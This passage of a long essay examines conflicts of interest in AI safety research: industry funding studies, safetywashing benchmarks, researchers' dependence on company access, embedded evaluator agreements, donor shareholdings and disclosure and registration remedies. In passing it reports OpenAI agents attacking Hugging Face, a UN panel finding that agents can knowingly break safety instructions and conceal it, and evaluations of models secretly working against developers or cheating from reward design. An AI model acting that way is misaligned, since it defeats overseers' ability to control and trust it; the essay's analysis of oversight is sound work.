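The study's best-known figures exaggerate the difference. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h of the group's papers have at least h citations each. So an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893.

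Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose the most cited of 100 papers has 400 citations, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. Twenty of them have at least 20 citations, so the h-index is 20 and the "high-impact" share is 20%. If four such groups are combined, the same papers form a group of 400 with an h-index of 40, and the share falls to 10%. The group with other funding was about five times as large as the industry-funded group, so much of the gap between 12% and 4% could come from size alone.

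The researchers also found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and wrongly took it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The proportion accounted for is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

They also describe industry-funded research as more insular, mostly citing other industry-funded work. Industry-funded papers cited such work about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but papers with other funding and papers with none favoured their own group even more. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, which was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a difference of about seven weeks.

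These findings do not show that funding caused the papers to be cited more. Companies may give grants to laboratories that are already well known, or favour fast-growing subjects, where papers generally get more citations.

The papers listed in the table as having no funding may also include some of the companies' own, since Google employees have little reason to thank Google for funding their paper. If so, the table does not cleanly compare company-backed research with independent research.

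People also cite company work because they use it. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model. They recorded the sources of the models, datasets and previous best results. Papers with a company author were the source at least three times as often as expected, given that they made up 13.3% of the field's main archive that year.

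The excess would be much smaller if the baseline were this conference rather than the archive. Of the 100 papers they read, 44 had a company author, a far higher share than in the archive. The study is about access dependence, not grants, and Aitken and colleagues say it does not prove that industry has captured the field.

Statistics in this area can also change meaning as one paper cites another. Gnewuch and Ruas say the Grey Hoodie study found that 59% of papers on ethics in top AI journals had an author with financial ties to Big Tech. The figure comes from 10 of 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*, which are not AI journals.

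### What companies and universities study

The evidence closest to AI safety comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They identified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research.

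The study groups papers by the author's employer, not by who funded the work, so a Stanford professor with a Google grant belongs to the university group. If grants shift what professors study, both groups would shift in the same direction and the difference between them would shrink. The study can show what companies choose to publish on, but people could easily cite it as evidence of how company money affects academics, which it can't show.

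The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini model sort the safety papers by subject, using titles and abstracts. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a product's release. Universities gave much more prominence to ethics and bias. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of companies' generative AI papers and 12% of universities'.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to risks that appear once people are using a product. They found such words in only 4% of company papers and conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The figure for universities was 6%. Dividing their counts by each group's total number of papers gives a more detailed comparison:

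| Subject found by keyword | Company papers, per 1,000 | University papers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
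| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published relatively little on medicine and misinformation, but twice as much on accuracy, which customers notice. There was almost no difference on persuasion and flattery, the topics they might be expected to be most reluctant to publish on. Several of these results are based on fewer than ten company papers, so a few more papers could change them.

Some of the differences may have causes other than companies avoiding bad news. Several of the universities have medical schools and nearby hospitals, which makes medical research easier for them. The keywords were also crude. For example, the medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper on diagnosis that used none of them. The researchers also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with a new model, even though companies discuss persuasion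 and misuse in them.

They attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to the influence of ideas about existential risk, but did not test either explanation. Universities have published little on the same subjects, which would be odd if company incentives were the main cause. University researchers also lack the companies' records of how people use their products, so the paper proposes giving outsiders access to those records.

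A survey of researchers suggests other obstacles. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia, and interviewed 17. They asked why the field does so little research with human participants, which is usually needed to study addiction or persuasion. Respondents most often cited a lack of time, funding and access to participants. Those in technical fields also tended to value such research less, and some interviewees complained of a preference for results that fit on a single numerical scale.

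The sample came mainly from people connected with one conference, and the interviewees were more interested in human research than most. Still, their answers suggest an explanation that doesn't require companies to direct anyone's research. Researchers trained to test models will keep doing so if a study with hundreds of people takes a year and nobody will fund it. Company money could strengthen this habit, but the survey did not measure whether it had.

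### Benchmarks that track capability

Counting safety papers also assumes that work labelled as safety research makes models safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) questioned this assumption for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They feared that a company could train a larger model, score higher on a safety benchmark, and present this ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

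The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on well-known tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so the researchers could summarise each model's general ability in one number, which captured about 71% of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by this number and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and they treated anything under 40% as low.

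Two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with general ability: 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure MT-Bench was hardly distinguishable from another test of ability.

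A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still be useful for safety, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a higher score is poor evidence of any safety work beyond making the model more capable. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also mainly reward helpful answers, and someone worried about deception or sabotage might never have considered them safety tests. The figures come from models that are now old, such as Llama 3.

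Ren and colleagues compared models, not funders, so their paper provides no evidence that company money produced the overlap. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and university researchers can use the same benchmarks. A year later, Strauss and colleagues found that company safety research was concentrated on alignment and testing. If some of that work tracks general ability, the 16% of company papers on safety and reliability may include research that the companies would have done anyway to improve their products. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by subject and did not check whether the methods improved safety separately from ability, so the amount of such research is unknown.

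### A study that could test for sponsorship bias

None of these studies compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent AI safety papers, so none is an AI safety counterpart to the Cochrane review of drug studies.

A useful study would compare papers by company-backed and independent researchers on the same questions, so that a difference in subject is not mistaken for a difference in honesty. The questions might include whether a developer's safeguards stop people from extracting dangerous instructions, or whether a monitoring system catches an AI agent that breaks its rules. Before anyone read the results, a panel that included company employees and critics would write down which answer to each question would suit the company. The investigators would drop any question on which the panel could not agree.

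They would also need to record money and access separately:

| Who did the research | Company money | Special access or free credits |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with no support | No | No |
| Outsiders with access only | No | Yes |
| Outsiders with money only | Yes | No |
| Outsiders with both | Yes | Yes |
| Company employees | Salary | Yes |

By its own account, METR refuses company funding but accepts free tokens, so it would belong in the second row. So would recipients of Thinking Machines Lab's grants, who receive platform credits instead of cash. If papers in the second row favoured the companies as much as those in the fourth, a rule against taking money would do little good. Employees' papers should stay in their own row, because combining them with papers by grant-funded academics would make it impossible to tell what effect the grants had.

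Next, assistants would remove the names of authors, companies and models from each paper, as Heres and colleagues did with schizophrenia drugs. Two readers would judge separately whether the results favoured the company and whether the conclusions did. They would also guess who had paid for the research. If they guessed much better than chance, removing the names would not have hidden the funder. This is a real risk because specialists can often recognise a model from its behaviour.

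Suppose 60% of independent papers and 80% of company-funded papers reached favourable conclusions, about the ratio in the Cochrane review. With around 80 papers in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. To detect a difference between 60% and 70%, it would need about 360 in each. Both samples would have to be larger if a few teams had written many of the papers. Finding enough matched papers with known funding would probably be harder than reading them.

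Even a clear difference between funded and unfunded researchers would not show that money had changed anyone's conclusions. Investigators would also need to read what the funded researchers wrote before they received support. Suppose 70% of the funded group's papers were favourable before the grants and 75% afterwards, while the unfunded group's share rose from 55% to 60% over the same years. Both groups rose by five points, so the grants apparently changed nothing, and the companies had chosen people who already tended to reach conclusions the companies liked. If the funded group's share had instead risen from 55% to 75%, influence would be the more likely explanation.

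The investigators could read only published studies. If companies blocked the publication of some unfavourable studies, or researchers abandoned them to protect their access, the investigators could find no bias in their comparison even if there was a lot.

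## Who controls the models, the data and the right to publish

A company's power to block a study depends largely on what the researcher needs from the company. To link smoking with lung cancer, scientists needed people who smoked, people who didn't, and a record of who fell ill. Cigarette makers owned none of this, so they could attack the research and hide their own, but they could not stop Ochsner and DeBakey from publishing. Scientists established the harm decades before the industry's internal files became public.

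Drug companies have more control, because they usually run the trials of their own medicines. But the FDA can demand the data before a drug goes on sale.

People who study commercial AI models can get much of what they need only from the developer, and no American agency collects it as the FDA does for drugs. Access dependence is a researcher's need for a company's permission, models, data or computing power to study its product. It can affect research even when the company doesn't fund it.

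### What outsiders can study

Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect it, retrain it and publish the results without asking its developer. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model through its public interface and record the answers, which is enough for many studies of bias, flattery or refusals. Researchers can also interview chatbot users, much as they once questioned smokers, and ask these users to share their conversations.

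Researchers cannot see through an interface how the developer trained the model or what millions of other people have asked it. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one in 100,000 conversations, a researcher with 500 volunteers will probably never see it, but the company may have thousands of examples in its records.

Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI was evaluating the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so testing its public products might not have revealed the problem.

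The list that OpenAI published for its new outside assessors gives a fair picture of what other researchers lack. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers conclude they have to join a company to work on the best models. Some employees report having little more access than academics, and all of them give up some control over what they publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared. If he is right, the review causes agenda bias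 before anyone writes a paper, and leaves no rejected draft for an investigator to find. His account is anonymous and concerns one company, though it resembles what Reuters reported about Google.

### How social media companies withdrew access

Companies can also take access away after researchers have come to depend on it. In the mid-2010s most social media platforms let academics collect large amounts of data automatically. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how the platforms restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. X later told some researchers to delete everything they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Researchers can still gather public posts by scraping the site, but Elon Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after it used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech on X.

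Data that a company provides willingly can be wrong, and outsiders may have nothing to check it against. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from it. There is no indication that Meta left them out on purpose.

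Most of the available data was about what users did, not how the platforms' algorithms worked. This offers another explanation for why papers with company ties in Bak-Coleman's later survey tended to study user behaviour. Researchers may study users because they have data on them, regardless of who funds the research.

Meta is giving four laboratories data on teenagers through the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, but the laboratories may not ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories could not check that finding with the data they will receive.

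### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta worked with academics to study how misleading and inflammatory content on its platforms affected democracy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the two academics who led the project already had ties to the company. They could choose the other academics only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. Meta had to approve the design of every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

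The researchers' main defence was that they had preregistered their studies. Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of what will be tested and how it will be analysed, so that scientists cannot quietly drop an unwelcome result. The team cited these plans as assurance that they "didn't hide any of the results". They departed from the plans, but in one of the papers they disclosed about three dozen such changes, which is more candid than much of science.

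Preregistration could not protect the studies from a change in the platform. It later came out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period. The published papers did not mention the measures, so the journals' editors and reviewers could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution.

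The effect of temporary measures on a study depends on what the study compared. Suppose harmful posts normally make up 10% of what Facebook's algorithm shows people, and turning the algorithm off reduces this to 5%. If temporary measures have already brought the algorithm's figure down to 6%, an experiment will find a difference of one percentage point instead of five. Readers would then underestimate the algorithm's usual effect, even if the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, analysed the data perfectly and reported every result.

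The measures are easier to defend than the failure to disclose them. Few people would want a company to leave harmful posts up during an election for the sake of an experiment, and the results could still be accurate for the period studied. But readers needed to know that the period was unusual. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a continuing dispute over the project, adds that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own categories, such as its classification of posts.

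Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticise the statistics. In one experiment, people who stayed off the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time if the platform had no effect. The result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Meta's earlier papers on voter turnout, which reported a benefit, used a less strict standard. The correction is good practice, so the fairer complaint is that companies can apply stricter standards to harms than to benefits, and that readers may mistake "not significant" for "no effect".

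Meta decided which academics took part, which experiments they could run and what happened on the platform while they ran them. It had this control whether or not its money influenced the academics, and a rule against taking grants would not have removed it.

### What the September pledges produced

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who would depend on the companies in a similar way. Amodei said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Altman also spoke of "employee-like access".

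The companies attached conditions almost at once. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on seven principles that OpenAI published on 22 September. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company has broken a promise.

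Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were less generous in negotiations than in their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work.

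Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

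Redaction is difficult even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model cheats because of how its developer rewarded it during training. The reward method may be a valuable secret, but it is also the evidence that the next model will cheat too. If the company removes it from the report, readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to the original pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may object to them in public.

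OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as independent evaluators of its models and safeguards. Their terms differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
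| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff it can speak to | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about models used only inside the company |

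METR's access at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will be more like a contractor than an auditor. It will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

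### Talking to employees

An evaluator who can read every document may still not know which one matters. Employees can tell them, which is why much of the dispute over OpenAI's terms concerns conversations with employees.

Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before a substantive discussion with any employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

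Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer says that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, and Apollo can find no record of this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence least likely to be written down.

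Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. An independent scientist in Meta's election project could have told readers much more by describing what Meta would not let the team see or do. The right to do so is a real protection, but only if the evaluator knows what is missing.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. The dismissals may make other employees more careful, whichever account is right.

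The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four assessments worthwhile but says they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and the magazine's parent organisation discloses that it has sued OpenAI. Both criticisms are about breadth of access, and OpenAI concedes part of the point by describing a "first phase".

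The new terms still give evaluators far more time than they had before. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack were first invited to OpenAI for two days and worked there for six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

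### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

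The arrangement with Accenture also seems hard to reconcile with the conditions described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, which bar evaluators from owning shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. METR, which says it refuses money from AI companies, fits those conditions much better.

An evaluator's funding does not determine what it can publish. A self-funded nonprofit with Anthropic's lowest tier of access would still need the company's permission to publish. A paid firm whose contract guaranteed its right to publish could be freer to report bad news, though it would have to consider whether the client would hire it again.

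The companies also choose their evaluators, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power as lopsided. Industrial selection could therefore work through access as well as money. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of harsh and lenient evaluators, all of them honest. Each year it invites back 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the harsh ones, and does not replace the others. After four rounds, about one in six remaining evaluators is harsh. This can happen without anyone changing a report or making a threat, and the company could give a respectable reason for each decision, such as cost or a change in priorities.

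The example assumes that evaluators never adapt, but an evaluator that depends on a single company for its best work might soften its language to keep its place. One with several companies to choose from would have less reason to. A measure under discussion in October would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but also make each evaluator more dependent on its current host.

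### Donors who own shares in AI companies

A nonprofit that refuses company money has to raise funds elsewhere. According to Transformer, American government agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving, the best known of these donors, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article.

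Some of these donors own shares in the companies that their grantees study. Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving have replied that he gets no personal benefit from his foundation's Anthropic shares and that Coefficient Giving did not receive them. This answers the suspicion that anyone is funding AI safety to get rich, but the foundation still has an interest in the share price because it can give more away if its shares are worth more.

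Suppose a foundation has $5 billion, with $2 billion of it in one AI company. It considers a $10 million grant for an investigation that might reduce the company's value by 2%. If that happens, the foundation loses $40 million, four times the size of the grant. A donor who cares only about doing good could still hesitate, since the $40 million would have paid for other worthwhile research.

One argument for deliberately holding shares in AI companies is that, if AI becomes more dangerous as the companies prosper, a foundation with shares will have the most money when it is most needed. This is a reasonable strategy for funding technical research. It suits a funder of watchdogs less well, because the funder loses money when a watchdog finds something seriously wrong.

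The evidence so far does not show which consideration has more influence. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so a donor with Anthropic shares risked little. An equally candid investigation of Anthropic would be a better test. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges to give away most of their shares, many more organisations could be in Redwood's position.

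Donors can also shape a field through their preferences, regardless of what they own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, grantmakers outside Anthropic funded the same subjects as the company did. This could happen without any financial motive, because the people involved know one another well. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and similar organisations. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith.

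### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

On 21 September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and reports to governments, published its first brief, on the Hugging Face attack. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's findings that OpenAI's agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

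Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN's announcement of the brief had described all 40 members as independent. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but this does not mean it admitted that the findings were biased.

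It is unclear which conclusion such donors would have wanted. The brief was unwelcome to OpenAI because the panel blamed neglected security practices as well as the way companies train agents. Someone who shares Kayser-Bril's view could answer that warnings about uncontrollable AI help the whole industry. A donor with money in a rival company might also not mind criticism of OpenAI.

The panel also has members with much closer ties to AI companies, and these ties are public. One, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. In AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), she said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has an interest in keeping people calm about AI, but many researchers with no tie to any company would agree with her. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was more alarmed and said the attack raised serious questions about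 how companies train AI agents.

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticised the UN panel for failing to address its independence from industry or from the governments that appoint its members. Part of the problem goes back to the panel's creation. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change decide its rules of procedure together, including its policy on conflicts of interest.

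## Which safeguards carry over

If AI companies resemble tobacco companies, the obvious remedy is to bar or sharply limit their financial ties to the people who study their products. If they are more like drug companies, they can keep paying for research as long as they follow rules, which in medicine are mainly disclosure and trial registration. Research on car exhaust offers a third arrangement, in which companies and the government fund one institute and independent scientists decide how to spend the money.

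### Disclosure

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender were collecting signatures for an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose their ties to industry. O'Connor, who had helped write both the social media survey and the paper on distraction research, told *Science* that contact between industry and philosophers had grown a great deal in five years (quoted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). About 170 people had signed by the time O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*.

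Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* asks authors to disclose jobs, consultancies, grants and shares, as well as unpaid work, close personal relationships with company employees, and "in-kind access to data or models". The last item matters a great deal in AI because an ordinary funding statement would miss free tokens and special access.

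Victor Kumar, who wrote *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, supports disclosure but objects that the letter singles out industry. He concedes that its rule would cover all outside funding. His complaint is that disclosing a tie lowers a paper's credibility only if readers distrust the funder. He thinks most philosophers distrust AI companies and approve of progressive foundations, so the same rule would count against a paper funded by Google but not one funded by Mellon. (He discloses that the John Templeton Foundation supported his own essay.)

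O'Connor replied to a similar point in the comments on her post, writing that when an industry gets involved in academic research, it is often trying to protect a dangerous product. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, answered that religious and political organisations can do the same. Their exchange supports applying the rule to every funder, but it gives no reason to exempt companies.

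Kumar also doubts that disclosure will satisfy people who compare AI with tobacco. He argues that people want Philip Morris's scientists to stop, not just to add a note to their papers. In the comments on the post, Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether the letter was also calling for journals to turn away industry-funded papers. Callender answered that it asked only for "transparency, not disassociation", although he thinks separation is right for tobacco and public health. He said that his own university system, the University of California, can accept tobacco money but has to put it through a special review. The tension Kumar identifies is real, because the letter cites the tobacco industry to justify a remedy that public health researchers found inadequate for tobacco.

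Lin worried about the burden on authors. He asked whether he would have to declare a conference that had paid his travel costs, and doubted that he could identify every sponsor from the past 20 years. Another commenter suggested that each author keep a public register of interests and refer to it in every paper. Universities could supply much of the information. According to the International Science Council, they track their funding carefully, but apparently none publishes all its contracts, grants and gifts. A register based on their records would depend less on authors' memory and honesty, which often failed in the social media survey.

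Even complete disclosure may not protect readers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid people to guess the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a figure for each. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when the guessers knew about the conflict of interest. Guessers who knew discounted the advice by about $6 on average instead of $3, but this did not make up for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have inflated their figures because they expected to be discounted, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

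Guessing the value of coins is very different from publishing research, where authors who exaggerate risk their reputations and other scientists can check the work. Advisers in this experiment also could not refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose in *Nothing to Declare*, and those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore work better as a deterrent to accepting money than as a warning to readers.

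Experiments on how disclosure affects readers have had mixed results. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a company had funded it, but they marked down rigorous trials as much as weak ones. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly chose which reviewers at a medical journal saw authors' disclosures. Reviewers gave the papers about the same ratings either way.

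Jocalyn Clark, an editor at *PLoS Medicine*, told Williams, a science journalist, that relying on disclosure doesn't address the conflict of interest itself. Some scholars want conflicts to have consequences, and ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, discusses a proposal to give heavily conflicted research less weight when its author seeks promotion. This would discourage researchers from accepting company money, but it would also penalize good work by people who had no other way to do it.

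Disclosure still takes little effort, and without it investigators could hardly compare funded research with independent research. In AI it would have to cover credits and access, and apply to editors and reviewers as well as authors. A rule for journals would also miss much AI safety research, which companies and nonprofits publish on their own websites.

### Registration

Before a trial starts, investigators record in a public registry which treatments they will compare, how many patients they will enrol and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law made registration and the reporting of results compulsory for many trials.

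Naming the outcome in advance stops investigators from choosing the most favorable one afterwards. Suppose a team tests a drug that does nothing and measures 20 unrelated outcomes. The usual test of statistical significance has a 5% chance of a false positive on each, so the team has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. If the team had to name one outcome beforehand, the chance would be 5%.

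In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for a change of this kind in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute.

| Trials published | Number | Main outcome publicly registered in advance | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
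| Before 2000 | 30 | None | 17 (57%) |
| From 2000 | 25 | All | 2 (8%) |

This is a very large drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that registration caused it. Heart patients were already getting better treatment by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether investigators had switched from placebo comparisons to comparisons with other drugs, which would have made success harder, and found no such change.

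They also found that trials with company co-funding were no more likely to succeed than trials without it. If registration did cause much of the fall, it was restraining scientists with government grants, who had their own hopes and career interests. AI researchers with no company money might need the same restraint.

A registry also needs someone to enforce its rules. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked thousands of trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that only 41% had met the deadline. The law allowed large fines, but the government had not collected any.

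Registration would be most useful in AI for tests that a company runs before releasing a model. The company could file a list of planned tests with an outside body, stating how many times it would run each one and what result would count as a failure. Outsiders could later check the published safety report against the list to see whether anything was missing. The body could keep dangerous or easily gamed test questions confidential until after the release.

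Preregistration suits exploratory work less well. A researcher studying how a model represents deception internally may not know what to measure until the work is well under way. A plan registered at the start could soon be obsolete, or be too vague to rule anything out. Researchers could explore without a plan, label the result exploratory, and then register a second study to test the findings on a different model. Many would probably skip the second study unless journals or funders rewarded it.

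Cheating on registration is also easier in AI, because a researcher can run experiments in an afternoon and then register the design that worked. A drug company cannot quickly and secretly run a trial with 2,000 patients before registering it. For unreleased models, a developer could withhold access until the evaluator had filed a plan. For public models, the developer's usage records might show when testing began, though only the developer would have them.

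Some journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared psychology papers accepted this way with ordinary ones. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 44% of the papers accepted in advance and 96% of the others. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because psychologists may have chosen riskier hypotheses when acceptance did not depend on the result. Early acceptance still removes one reason for dropping an unwelcome finding, since the researchers know a journal will publish it.

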